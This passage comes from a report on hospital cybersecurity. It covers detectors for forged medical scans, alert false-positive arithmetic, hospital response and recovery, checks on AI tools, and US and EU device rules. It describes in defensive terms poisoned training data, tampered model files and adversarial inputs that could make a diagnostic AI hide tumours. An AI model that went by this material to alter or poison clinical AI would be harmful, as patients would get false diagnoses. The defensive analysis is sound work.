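| Li and colleagues (MedForensics) | 116,000 images: ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides, MRI, CT and X-ray | Whole image | 91.6% accuracy | 86.6% accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues (MedForge) | 90,000 images: chest X-ray, brain MRI and retina | Disease added or removed | 99.2% accuracy | 93.9% accuracy, on a mix of seen and unseen generators |
| Raciti and colleagues (K-space signature) | 1,200 real brain MRI scans, plus synthetic ones | Whole scan | Over 99% accuracy | 55–100% accuracy |
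| Pontorno and colleagues (HexMIL) | 8,577 altered chest CT scans, plus the CT-GAN scans and genuine ones | Nodules added or removed | – | 92.0% AUC on average |

The last column matters most to a hospital, because an attacker is unlikely to use only the generators that a detector was trained on. The MedForge figure of 93.9% is probably too optimistic, because the test included forgeries from all ten image editors and the detector had trained on six of them. If it still caught about 99% of forgeries from those six, the reported averages imply that it caught only about 87% from the other four. It also wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine images in that test, compared with less than 1% when it had trained on all ten editors.

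MedForensics and the K-space study are less relevant to malware in an archive because they used wholly synthetic images, and editing part of a real scan leaves fewer traces. Li and colleagues' detector easily beat the three specialists they tested, who were right between 68% and 74% of the time. Its accuracy was lowest for X-rays (83%) and highest for ultrasound (99%). The 86.6% figure for images from a generator it had not seen comes from one test on 2,000 retinal images, and a few new examples raised it by about two percentage points without retraining.

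The K-space method had trouble with unfamiliar equipment as well as unfamiliar fakes. When Raciti and colleagues trained it on scans from one manufacturer and fakes from one source, its accuracy on scanner models it had never seen ranged from 49% to 93%. They attribute the 55% result for unseen generators to a badly placed cut-off, since the detector still scored every fake higher than the real scans. This is convincing, but a hospital has to choose the cut-off before it knows which scans are fake. A badly placed cut-off also doesn't explain the results on unseen scanners, where the AUC was only 68–79%. A hospital that replaced its scanner might no longer be able to trust the detector.

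Of the detectors, HexMIL was tested on alterations most like those in the CT-GAN experiment. Pontorno and colleagues trained it on scans altered by one generator at a time and tested it on scans altered by three others. The AUC ranged from 84% to 99% and averaged 92%, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector. The point it marked as most suspicious was inside the altered area about 71% of the time, which could help a radiologist decide where to look. All the scans came from the same public collection of lung CTs, so the tests don't show how it would perform on another hospital's scanners.

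These detectors are designed to find only alterations that involve a generated image. A genuine scan under the wrong patient's name has no artificial texture, and neither does a false glucose reading. To detect those, a hospital would need digital signatures, separate copies of the data to compare, or a check on the patient.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when forgeries are rare. In the earlier example, malware altered 90 of 18,000 scans before anyone noticed. Suppose that the hospital runs all of them through a detector that catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones:

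correct alerts = 90 × 0.95 ≈ 86

false alarms = 17,910 × 0.02 ≈ 358

share of alerts that are correct = 86 ÷ (86 + 358) = 86 ÷ 444 ≈ 19%

The detector classifies roughly 98% of scans correctly, but only about one in five of its alerts would be for a scan that had been altered. It would also miss four or five altered scans.

The detector would still be useful after a confirmed attack, because staff could reread only the 444 scans it flagged instead of all 18,000. At six minutes each, that would take about 44 hours instead of 1,800. But rereading a scan may not show whether it was altered, since radiologists often can't recognise a good forgery. Staff would need to compare each flagged scan with a separate copy or examine the patient again.

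Routine use of this detector is harder to justify. A department that reads 200 scans a day would get about four false alarms a day, even if nobody ever attacked it. Staff who had investigated hundreds of alerts without finding a forgery would probably stop taking them seriously.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching the last few forgeries. If the detector caught all 90 altered scans but flagged 2% of genuine ones, only 20% of its alerts would be correct. If it caught 95% of altered scans but flagged only 0.1% of genuine ones, it would raise about 18 false alarms, and 83% of its alerts would be correct. At the 7% false alarm rate that Chen and colleagues measured with four editors left out of training, it would raise nearly 1,300 false alarms. Their test set also contained twice as many forgeries as genuine images, so its results give little idea of how many alerts would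 be wrong in a hospital.

A failed signature is much stronger evidence of alteration than a detector's alert, because two different files almost never produce the same hash value by chance. But it doesn't prove an attack, since a harmless format change or a certificate error can also make a signature fail. A hospital would want to rule these out first.

### Checking a result against the patient

Clinicians can also check a suspicious result against other evidence. This works for both images and readings, though it is often easier for readings. The evidence is most useful if it reaches the clinician by a separate route, because malware that changed the result might also have changed anything stored or displayed beside it.

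The quickest check is usually to compare a result with the patient's earlier ones. A radiologist can see whether a large tumour was absent a month ago, or whether a nodule that had been there for years has suddenly disappeared. Staff can compare a reading with the patient's recent trend, and many laboratories already compare a new blood result with the previous one. Real disease can also change quickly, so a surprising difference is a reason to check further rather than to reject the result. Malware could also have altered an earlier scan stored in the same archive, so a copy from another hospital or on the patient's own disc would be better evidence.

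Many readings are easy to repeat. A nurse can take another blood pressure reading in a minute, but a second CT takes longer and exposes the patient to more radiation. Repeating the scan on the same machine should reveal a change made to the first scan in the archive, but it may not help if the malware is on the scanner. Repeat readings can also differ a little without tampering, because blood pressure and glucose change from minute to minute.

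A second device can catch a fault or malware that affects only the first. A finger-prick meter can check a glucose sensor, and a nurse can count a patient's pulse by hand if the monitor shows an unlikely heart rate. Doctors might check an image with a different scanner or another type of test, such as an ultrasound of a suspected liver tumour. The second result should not pass through the same software before anyone sees it. If two heart sensors feed one infected central monitor, it could show a false rate of 150 for both, even though either bedside screen would show the true rate.

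Clinicians can also compare the result with the patient's condition. The medical experts who advised Chen and colleagues suggested checking whether the usual effects of a disease are missing. A large brain tumour, for example, would normally push nearby tissue aside or cause swelling, and a forged one might do neither. The experts also suggested checking whether the disease had developed at a believable pace. The researchers used this advice to write explanations for training their detector, but did not test whether the advice helps doctors find forgeries.

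A patient's symptoms can suggest that a reading is wrong. A person whose phone shows a glucose of 270 mg/dL but who is shaky, sweating and confused may actually have low glucose, and should check with a finger-prick test before taking insulin. But some people who have had diabetes for many years no longer get these warning signs. Early lung cancer often causes no symptoms either, so if someone has removed a tumour from a scan, the patient may feel well and give the doctor no reason to doubt it.

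## What should hospitals do before, during and after an attack?

Most published advice for hospitals covers keeping attackers out and treating patients when systems fail. Much of it should also make results harder to falsify, because attackers who alter results need access to hospital systems, as ransomware attackers do. Far less advice covers what to do when results may already be false, so some of the steps below, especially those for AI tools, are inferred from related recommendations.

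The main text for imaging departments is *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025), a joint white paper by SIIM, the imaging informatics society, and the American College of Radiology (ACR). It is meant to replace guidance that the two societies issued in 2019 with the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025) sets out who should do what in radiology and radiotherapy.

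The US Department of Health and Human Services' *HPH Cybersecurity Performance Goals* lists voluntary goals for healthcare organisations of every kind, with ten "essential" goals as a minimum and ten "enhanced" ones for those ready to go further. A proposed federal rule would make some measures compulsory, including encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards". But the government has delayed the rule until at least July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026).

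The European Commission drew up an action plan for hospital cybersecurity in January 2025, as Keen reports. In England, large NHS organisations assess themselves against the Cyber Assessment Framework, written by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The framework overlaps heavily with the American advice, covering equipment records, suppliers, backups and rehearsed recovery.

### Before an attack: equipment, networks and accounts

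A hospital first needs a list of its connected devices. HHS recommends including equipment that the IT department doesn't manage or know about, so that staff can respond faster when someone discovers a new flaw. The IT department can't easily compile this list alone. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* (Lung, 2026) advises perfusionists, who run heart-lung machines during surgery, to review their list of devices with IT staff. A heart-lung machine, for example, may send its records to an outside company whose security the hospital may not control.

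Siochi and colleagues recommend that medical physicists also draw a diagram of the real devices in their department, the connections between them and where data are stored. They want it mainly for outages, but it should also help after an attack that alters results, because it would show which systems a false image could have reached and where an original might survive.

HHS lists the inventory as an enhanced goal and fixing known vulnerabilities as an essential one. The essential goal mainly covers systems exposed to the internet, which may explain why HHS puts it first. But a hospital can't fix a flaw in a scanner it doesn't know it has, so it makes sense to start with the inventory.

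HHS recommends segmentation, another enhanced goal, because it limits how far an intruder can move. Siochi and colleagues prefer to separate medical equipment from the general hospital network with a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections. Related machines can share one firewall and communicate freely behind it. A CT scanner needs to fetch its worklist and send images to the PACS, but it doesn't need to accept connections from a computer at reception. The permitted connections are still a risk, and a firewall around the scanner wouldn't stop malware in the PACS from altering a scan after it arrived.

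Four of HHS's essential goals concern accounts:

- require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for accounts that people can reach from the internet
- give each user their own login, so that unusual activity stands out
- keep administrator accounts separate from everyday ones, so that a stolen everyday password gives an intruder less control
- close accounts promptly when staff leave.

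Individual logins are especially useful against altered results. If six technologists share one account, an audit log can't show which of them replaced a scan, or whether an outsider did.

### Before an attack: patches and old machines

AuntMinnie reports that the ACR and SIIM recommend installing updates regularly and using the manufacturer's latest security settings. They also advise departments to close unused network ports and let computers run only approved programs. A list of approved programs should suit a scanner better than an office laptop, because a scanner's software rarely changes.

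Updates can also cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and radiologists reportedly had to write reports by hand and delay less urgent cases, according to Radiology Business' *How radiology groups can contain damage from future cyberattacks*. Siochi and colleagues warn against installing untested operating system updates on critical clinical systems. A hospital therefore has to weigh the risk of installing a faulty update against the risk of delaying a needed one, and it can reduce both by testing each update on one machine before installing it on the rest.

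Some equipment can't be updated. Lung explains that hospitals keep it because it does something critical, costs too much to replace or is familiar to staff. Small devices may also lack the battery life or processing power for encryption. The usual advice is to isolate devices like these. Siochi and colleagues note that a firewall inside the equipment can reduce the need for operating system patches, because it lets so little traffic through.

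### Before an attack: backups, suppliers and rehearsals

The ACR and SIIM recommend backups and note that cloud systems allow fast recovery. Hospitals should also keep a copy offline, because ransomware can lock any backup it can reach, as the Irish health service found when it relied on the attackers' key to unlock its data. None of HHS's 20 goals is specifically about backups, but the one on incident planning covers restoration.

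A full backup may take weeks to restore, so a hospital also needs a small set of information it can use immediately. Siochi and colleagues call backups of patients' contact details, schedules and treatment plans essential. When the University of Vermont Medical Center lost its systems in October 2020, radiotherapy staff had to ask patients for their phone numbers as they arrived for cancelled appointments. Printing a list of the following week's patients every evening would have prevented this.

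HHS makes supplier checks an essential goal and prompt discovery of suppliers' incidents a separate, enhanced goal. Siochi and colleagues advise particular care with cloud systems that exchange clinical data. The 2021 attack on Elekta's cloud left Yale New Haven Health unable to treat more than 200 cancer patients for over a week, because its treatment machines got their plans from that cloud. A hospital can ask a supplier how work would continue if the cloud were unavailable, and how soon the supplier would report an intrusion. If the supplier provides AI results, the hospital should ask about false results as well as outages.

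Hospitals then need to rehearse. The ACR and SIIM suggest that departments appoint "downtime champions" to lead frequent exercises, according to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance*. Lung recommends keeping printed copies of the procedures, because staff can't open an electronic manual on a locked computer. The plan has to cover more than one shift, since about 30% of unplanned radiology IT outages lasted at least 12 hours in a 2015 study cited in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

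Cyberattack rehearsals usually start with a screen going blank. A hospital could add a rehearsal in which the screen works but shows a false result, so that staff practise deciding whom to tell and what to stop using. This suggestion is an inference from the general advice to rehearse likely threats.

### Isolating systems without cutting off care

Disconnecting infected systems quickly can stop malware from spreading, but it can also cut off care. Patel and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which connections staff can block immediately and which they must first discuss with clinicians. For connections that need discussion, the plan should name a safe, limited way of working, another source of the same information and a manual alternative.

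Disconnecting patient monitors would stop their readings and alarms from reaching the nurses' station. Straw and colleagues link lost connections of this kind to reported deaths of unborn babies. Before disconnecting the monitors, a hospital would need to put enough staff at the bedsides to watch the screens. Straw and colleagues also found social media accounts of door locks failing and preventing life-saving treatment, so a hospital's plan for an attack has to cover non-medical equipment too.

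Some patients will be in the middle of a procedure when a hospital disconnects its equipment, so staff should check each procedure room first. In RSNA's *Radiology Departments Can Prevent and Respond to Cyberattacks*, Po-Hao Chen, the white paper's lead author, gives the example of a patient getting a central line, a tube into a large vein. A hospital that keeps its PACS in the cloud would also lose access to its scans if it cut its internet connection.

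The ACR and SIIM advise radiology practices to set up a response team, an incident command team and a technology team. Their work includes finding out how far the attack has spread, checking whether the backups are usable, and dealing with the police and insurers. Putting one team in command makes it less likely that a technician will disconnect a ward without telling its nurses.

Scanners can often work without a network connection. After ransomware hit a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's referral network in 2020, the clinic disconnected that hospital to protect the others. Siochi and colleagues describe how radiologists there read images on the scanners' own screens, wrote their reports on paper and saved the images to discs. If a hospital suspects that malware is altering scans in its archive, staff could read the most urgent scans at the scanner in the same way, before the images reach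 the archive, and leave the archive running. This is an inference, and the approach would fail if the malware were on the scanner.

Radiotherapy machines are harder to run offline. Some can load a treatment plan from a local file in their normal clinical mode. Others can work offline only in service mode, which is meant for engineers and bypasses many safety features. Siochi and colleagues advise against using service mode unless there is no alternative, and then only with extra checks. They say patients should know about the added risk and weigh it against the risk of waiting.

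At the Provision Center for Proton Therapy, a ransomware attack disabled the planning system, the phones and the shared network, but the proton machines could still run on their own. Staff watched patients during treatment through their own webcams, with cables running under the doors. They carried scans and plans on USB drives, which they checked for malware before each use. Within four days of the first system failures, the centre was treating 40 patients a day.

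Siochi and colleagues recommend that hospitals arrange help from other hospitals in advance, ideally ones with similar equipment. Some Yale patients could continue treatment at a nearby hospital because its machine matched Yale's. A different machine may require a new scan and treatment plan. They also suggest recording a priority of 1, 2 or 3 in every patient's orders during normal care. Staff could then decide within hours whom to treat first and whom to transfer.

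Nearby hospitals also need a warning, because the San Diego attack filled neighbouring emergency departments with patients. A call on the first morning would let them bring in extra staff. If the attack may have altered results, the warning should also cover scans and reports sent with transferred patients, so that the receiving hospital doesn't rely on false results. The advice about scans and reports is an inference.

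### Restoring systems in clinical order

Patients may depend on temporary arrangements for months after an attack, as they did at the University of Vermont Medical Center. Within two weeks, its radiotherapy department was treating patients using a substitute records system. The hospital's main electronic record took about a month to restore, and radiology viewing took 40 days. The radiotherapy department didn't get its original database back until January, three months after the attack.

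To protect the patients whom Straw and colleagues found most at risk, a hospital should therefore restore emergency imaging, urgent blood tests and monitoring first, then cancer treatment and support for patients with devices at home, and leave routine bookings until later. But the systems that these services depend on have to be repaired even earlier. A laboratory system is of little use if nobody can log in, for example, so the login service may need repair before any clinical program. This order is inferred from the harms that Straw and colleagues recorded, and each hospital would have to adapt it.

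A restored system also needs testing before staff rely on it. Siochi and colleagues recommend an end-to-end test after every change that could affect data or calculations, including a switch to a backup system. For radiotherapy, physicists might scan a test object of known size, send the images through the planning system and confirm that the machine delivers the planned dose. This tests the connections between the machines as well as the machines themselves. 24x7 reports that AdvaMed, the trade association for US device makers, has also published steps for restoring imaging equipment and verifying its integrity after an attack.

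Staff then have to add the paper records to the electronic ones. At the Cleveland Clinic's affiliate, staff sent each image to the PACS by hand and dictated the reports again. Siochi and colleagues make physicists responsible for ensuring that each patient's record shows the full radiation dose, including any given during the outage, because an unrecorded session could lead to an overdose later.

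A hospital that suspects altered results has a reason not to wipe the infected machines immediately, because the altered files and logs may be the only evidence of which patients were affected and when. Copying the disks before reinstalling the software would delay recovery slightly but could save months of rechecking. Vermont's staff restored their systems during a forensic investigation, which suggests that a hospital can investigate and recover at the same time, though recovery there was slow.

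### What should a hospital do about its AI tools?

The ACR and SIIM recommend encryption, checks on vendors and monitoring for attacks to reduce the risks that AI adds, according to Radiology Business. These measures help protect a tool, but a hospital can't use them to decide when it is safe to switch the tool back on. The four steps in this table apply existing recommendations to AI.

| Step for an AI tool | Published recommendation it builds on | What is inferred |
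|---|---|---|
| Plan how to work without it | Alternative ways of working for clinical systems (Siochi and colleagues) | A plan for each AI tool |
| Record the approved version | Baseline settings for devices and systems (HHS) | Including the model file and its thresholds |
| Run cases with known answers | End-to-end tests after a change (Siochi and colleagues) | A fixed set of reference cases for each tool |
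| Review earlier results | Correcting patient records after an outage (Siochi and colleagues) | Rechecking results from the period in doubt |

Health Imaging's *Imaging AI adds value to patient data* reports a warning from Cleveland Clinic researchers that AI results may become critical to care, so an outage could harm patients. If the AI tool that normally sorts the reading queue fails, the department needs another rule, such as reading scans in order of the urgency on the request. It may also need more radiologists on duty. A patient whose insulin app stops working needs a written dosing plan and a finger-prick meter.

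The hospital or supplier could record the approved version by calculating a hash of the model file when the tool enters service and storing it on a separate computer. After an attack, a different hash would show that the file had changed. The record should also include the settings, because raising the score at which a tool marks a nodule could hide cancers without altering the model. If the tool runs in a supplier's cloud, the hospital would have to ask the supplier to check the file. Comparing hashes wouldn't detect tampering that happened before the hospital approved the file.

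Reference cases test whether the whole arrangement works, from the arrival of a scan to the display of the result. They are good at finding large changes but poor at finding rare ones. Suppose that an altered tool gives a false result in one case out of 200. The chance that a set of reference cases misses the problem is:

chance of missing it = 0.995^(number of cases)

With 100 cases, the hospital would have about a 61% chance of seeing no false results. It would need about 600 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and even that might not be enough if the attacker designed the change to affect only certain patients. The hash is therefore the better way to check whether someone has changed the model, though the reference cases are better for checking that the restored system gives sensible answers. The hospital should keep the reference cases and their answers offline so that malware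 can't alter them.

The hospital could check earlier results by running the restored tool on the original scans and comparing its answers with the original ones. In the earlier example of 18,000 scans in doubt, a tool that took one minute per scan would finish in 12.5 days on a single server. Radiologists would then review only the scans where the two answers differed. This works only if the hospital saved the original answers and the supplier can provide the same version of the tool.

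Comparing past results with those of a clean model would reveal false answers from an altered model, but not those caused by altered scans, because the clean model would probably give the same false answer when shown the same scan. To find those, the hospital would need separate copies of the images. Staff should first check results that led to treatment without a clinician's review, such as insulin doses, and negative results for serious diseases, since other tests are less likely to correct a false negative.

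### Do these measures work?

The October 2026 simulation by Patel and colleagues provides the clearest figures. It modelled a network of 100 systems in five groups, such as imaging or patient monitoring. Malware infected some systems at random and then had three chances to spread. The "cyber exposure" score counts infected systems, weighted by importance.

The segmented network had an average exposure of 14.5, with about 36 systems infected. The connected network, which had more links between the groups, had an average exposure of 22.6, with about 56 infected. This is the 56.3% increase that the paper reports, and it appears to come from one randomly generated network of each type. When the researchers repeated the comparison across 20 networks of each type, exposure was about 46% higher in the connected ones (21.4 compared with 14.7), which is probably a fairer estimate of the model's result.

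They also tested two kinds of control, prevention, which makes the first infections less likely, and containment, which slows their spread.

| Controls | Cyber exposure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | – |
| Containment only | 24.2 | 25.2% |
| Prevention only | 21.7 | 32.7% |
| Both | 12.9 | 60.1% |

If the two controls worked independently, together they would leave 0.748 × 0.673, or about 50%, of the original exposure. They left only 40%, probably because without controls the malware infected about 80 of the 100 systems. When malware is that widespread, blocking one route often fails because the malware reaches the same system by another.

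The researchers assumed in their model that full-strength prevention cuts the chance of a first infection by 75%. They state that none of the parameters are calibrated to real hospitals and that the results don't estimate how well controls work in practice. Five of the six researchers work for MediTechSafe, the device security company, and the sixth works for an IT support company. The simulation gives a good reason to combine measures, but a hospital shouldn't expect a 60% reduction from buying them.

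Isolating systems sooner also reduced exposure in the model. When staff isolated up to ten systems per round, waiting two rounds raised exposure by 26% compared with acting at once. But the model doesn't include the harm from disconnecting a device that a patient is using, so it can't show when isolating systems quickly would do more harm than good.

Observational evidence comes mostly from individual attacks. The proton machines at the Provision Center escaped infection, which Siochi and colleagues attribute to firewalls and the Linux operating system. Vermont's treatment planning system, which ran on the related system Unix, also escaped. Both cases are consistent with the advice to separate medical equipment, but the malware may have been able to attack only Windows, in which case the firewalls may have made no difference.

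Comparisons within the same attack are more informative. WannaCry reached many English hospital trusts on the same day and depended on a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, which is strong evidence that patching prevents infection by malware that uses a known flaw. In Ireland, the two organisations that detected the same attackers in time suffered far less damage than the national health service, but two are too few to separate the effect of monitoring from other differences, such as size.

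Security measures may also harm patients. Lung cites a study by Choi and colleagues which found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose at hospitals after a data breach. Repairs after a breach can take two to four years, and learning new systems can slow staff down. The study doesn't prove that the repairs caused the increase, but a few extra seconds at each login could matter in an emergency department. Hospitals should measure how long new security steps take in urgent care before introducing them everywhere.

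Straw and colleagues' review covers harms rather than defences, and it excluded papers that only proposed protective measures. To test directly whether defences reduce harm, researchers would need records of which hospitals had segmented networks, offline backups or regular drills before they were attacked. They could then compare deaths and delays, as Neprash and colleagues did for attacks in general. They would have to account for differences in hospital funding, since a hospital that can afford good security may also have more nurses.

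Until someone does such a study, hospitals can measure part of their own readiness. They can time staff as they find a particular device, restore one system from an offline backup or get an urgent blood result to a ward on paper. They can also alter a test scan of a dummy patient and see whether staff or software detect the change.

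## What must device makers do, and who enforces it?

A hospital can isolate an insecure scanner, but usually only the manufacturer can fix the scanner's software. In December 2022 the US Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires manufacturers to plan for such fixes before they sell a new connected device. It took effect on 29 March 2023, and the FDA enforces it. But most of the detailed advice on building secure devices is not binding. European law divides the duties differently.

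### What counts as a cyber device?

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines by three conditions. The device must be or contain software that the maker has validated, installed or authorised. It must also be able to connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The FDA interprets the second condition broadly. Under its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, a device meets it even if the maker never meant the device to go online. Bluetooth, a USB port or a serial port is enough. A CT scanner, a glucose sensor that sends readings to a phone and an AI program on a hospital server would all normally qualify.

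The duties begin when a company applies to sell a device. They apply to the main routes to market, including the 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The table separates what the law requires from what the FDA recommends.

| | Required by section 524B | Recommended by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to monitor, identify and address them in a reasonable time, and to disclose them | Name the staff responsible, list the sources they monitor and test the device periodically |
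| Fixes | Regular updates for known unacceptable flaws, and updates as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks | Justify the length of the update cycle, and record how long fixes take to develop and to reach devices |
| Software components | A software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in the product, submitted to the FDA | Add each component's support status and end-of-support date, and give the list to users |
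| Design | Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | Threat modelling, architecture views and security testing |

The law doesn't specify how many days "reasonable time" or "as soon as possible" means. The FDA expects the update cycle to depend on risk, so the maker of a connected thermometer might have longer to release a fix than the maker of a surgical robot. But the FDA also warns that an intruder could use a low-risk device to reach others on the same network.

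An SBOM is most useful when someone finds a flaw in a component that many products share. If the SBOMs are machine-readable, hospital staff can search them for the component, when they might otherwise have to ask every supplier whether its product contains it. But section 524B requires the maker to give the SBOM only to the FDA, so a hospital that wants a copy may need to ask for it in the purchase contract.

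An SBOM also can't show that a component is safe. The law requires it to list commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, but doesn't mention a model's weights or training data. If someone had altered the weights before the maker downloaded them, a complete and accurate SBOM might not reveal it.

### What does the FDA only recommend?

In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended but not required, and a company can use another approach that satisfies the law. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the cybersecurity guidance mandates no specific technical measures. The February version mainly updated the June 2025 version to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems.

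The recommendations still matter because FDA staff decide whether a product can go on sale. The FDA gives the example of software that sounds alarms at a central nursing station but lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. Staff could ask for more test data. If the data were inadequate, they would probably find that the product was not equivalent to the older product it was compared with, and the maker couldn't then sell it on the basis of equivalence.

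Threat modelling means working out in advance what an attacker could do to a device and how its design would prevent or limit the attack. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay data. A maker that follows this advice has to consider false data injection even if its own device is secure.

The FDA also advises makers to consider how easily someone could exploit a flaw, instead of estimating the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. A maker that follows this advice can't ignore the risk of altered results just because no case has been confirmed in a hospital.

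The agency recommends at least four architecture views, which are diagrams with explanations:

- The global system view shows the device and everything connected to it, such as the PACS, the hospital network and any cloud service.
- The multi-patient harm view shows how the system would resist or respond to an attack that could hurt many patients at once.
- The updateability and patchability view follows a software update from the maker's server to the device.
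- Security use case views show what could go wrong during particular functions, such as sending a reading or delivering treatment.

The FDA suggests testing a device by feeding it malformed data, scanning it for known flaws and looking for passwords written into the code. It also recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Makers should state how independent the testers were from the developers, and submit any outside tester's original report rather than a summary.

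In its guidance, the FDA treats authenticity as broader than integrity, because data can arrive unchanged and still come from the wrong source, such as malware posing as a patient's glucose sensor.

### Is there separate guidance for AI devices?

The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), the draft covers threats including data poisoning, manipulation of training data to bias a model, and inputs designed to deceive a model. It also covers the risk that someone could change the data a model works on so that its performance gradually gets worse.

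According to a legal summary from Faegre Drinker, makers of cyber devices should address these risks when they apply to sell a product. The FDA's draft guidance therefore deals with altered data and altered models much more directly than section 524B. But it will be a recommendation even when final, and it was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

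Section 524B already applies to any AI tool that meets the definition of a cyber device, and the February 2026 guidance expressly includes AI and cloud services. The FDA (2026) was at an earlier stage with generative AI in August, when it published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use it.

### One AI tool, from submission to a flaw found after sale

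Suppose a small company wants to sell a program that looks for lung nodules on chest CT scans. The program runs on a hospital server, and the company built it with an open-source imaging toolkit.

The program is a cyber device because it is software on a networked server that an intruder could attack. During design, the company should draw up a threat model that includes a false scan from the PACS, a replaced model file and a changed detection threshold. To catch a replaced model file, the company might have the program check the file's hash each time it starts. Section 524B doesn't require that check, but the company must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

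The company then applies to the FDA, probably through a 510(k). It must submit its SBOM, its plan for handling flaws, and any other information the FDA requires to show that its processes are adequate. It should add the threat model, the architecture views and the test reports. If the draft AI guidance becomes final in its present form, the company should also explain how it protected the training data.

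Once the program is on sale, the company must follow its plan and keep issuing updates. It should tell hospitals which network ports the program uses, where it stores its logs and when support will end. Hospitals can then write tighter firewall rules and plan to replace the program before updates stop.

Eighteen months later, a researcher reports a flaw in the toolkit, similar to the MONAI flaw of 2025, that lets a malicious model file run an attacker's code when the toolkit opens it. The company uses its SBOM to find which versions of its program contain the faulty toolkit. It then has to judge how serious the flaw is in its own product.

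If the program opens only the model file supplied with it, and checks that file first, the risk may be under control and the fix could wait for the next regular update. But if hospital staff can load other model files, an attacker might use one to take over the program and hide nodules. The company would probably have to treat this as a critical flaw and release a fix as soon as possible.

For uncontrolled risks, FDA guidance from 2016 encourages makers to tell customers within 30 days of learning about the flaw and to fix it within 60. A separate, binding regulation generally requires makers to report a correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it, if the correction is meant to reduce a risk to health. The FDA might not enforce this requirement if the maker meets the conditions in the 2016 guidance and knows of no serious harm.

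A fix that only improves security doesn't normally need a new 510(k). If the company also retrains the model to find smaller nodules, it might need one, unless it has already agreed on the change with the FDA. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers such agreements for AI software.

A flaw is hardest to deal with if someone used it before the fix arrived. Section 524B requires the company to have a plan for addressing "vulnerabilities and exploits", but doesn't expressly require it to help hospitals find past results that may be false. The FDA suggests that a device's instructions describe how it captures forensic evidence, such as log files. Without those logs, even a hospital that installed the fix the same day might not know which patients to recall.

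### How do the European rules compare?

The European Union has no direct equivalent of section 524B. Its security duties come from several laws, which apply to different organisations.

| Measure | Who it applies to | Main relevance to security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Device makers | Secure design and monitoring after sale | In application since May 2021, with extra time for many older products |
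| NIS2 Directive | Larger healthcare providers and device makers | Risk management and incident reporting | Countries had to adopt it by 17 October 2024 |
| AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Resistance to attacks on data and models | Duties for AI in medical devices set for 2 August 2027 when adopted; delay proposed |
| Hospital action plan | No binding duties | Advice, warnings and funding | Published in January 2025 |

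Under the Medical Device Regulation, makers must follow the state of the art when they develop software, including in information security. They must also state the minimum IT security a device needs, such as protection against unauthorised access. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker's evidence before the product goes on sale. National authorities supervise the market afterwards.

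A maker must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously ill. A false result that harmed someone could count as a serious incident, provided somebody recognised it as false. The regulation doesn't mention an SBOM. The EU's newer Cyber Resilience Act requires one for many digital products but excludes medical devices because they have their own rules.

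NIS2 puts more of the responsibility on hospitals. They must manage risks from their suppliers and their own systems. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. A fuller notification follows within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the European Commission formally warned 19 countries in May 2025 that they had not fully adopted the directive, so hospitals' duties have depended partly on which country they are in.

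The AI Act is the most explicit of these laws about altered results. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The FDA's draft guidance covers similar threats, but in Europe measures against them would be a legal requirement. The lung nodule program would count as high-risk because a notified body has to assess it as a medical device.

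The timetable for those requirements is uncertain. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date they would start to apply to AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. A maker should confirm which of these changes have become law before relying on the extra time.

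The action plan for hospitals offers help but imposes no duties. The Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to set up a support centre for healthcare and an early warning service. It also suggested that countries give smaller hospitals vouchers to spend on security. The plan is mainly about keeping attackers out and recovering from ransomware. An early warning about a flaw in imaging software could also help prevent altered results, but a hospital with a voucher would still need its supplier to write the fix.

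### What happened to the proposed HIPAA security rule?

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to US hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It doesn't cover a company merely because it makes devices, but the maker of the lung nodule program would probably be covered if it ran the program in its own cloud. The existing rule requires organisations to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information, but they have considerable freedom in how they do so.

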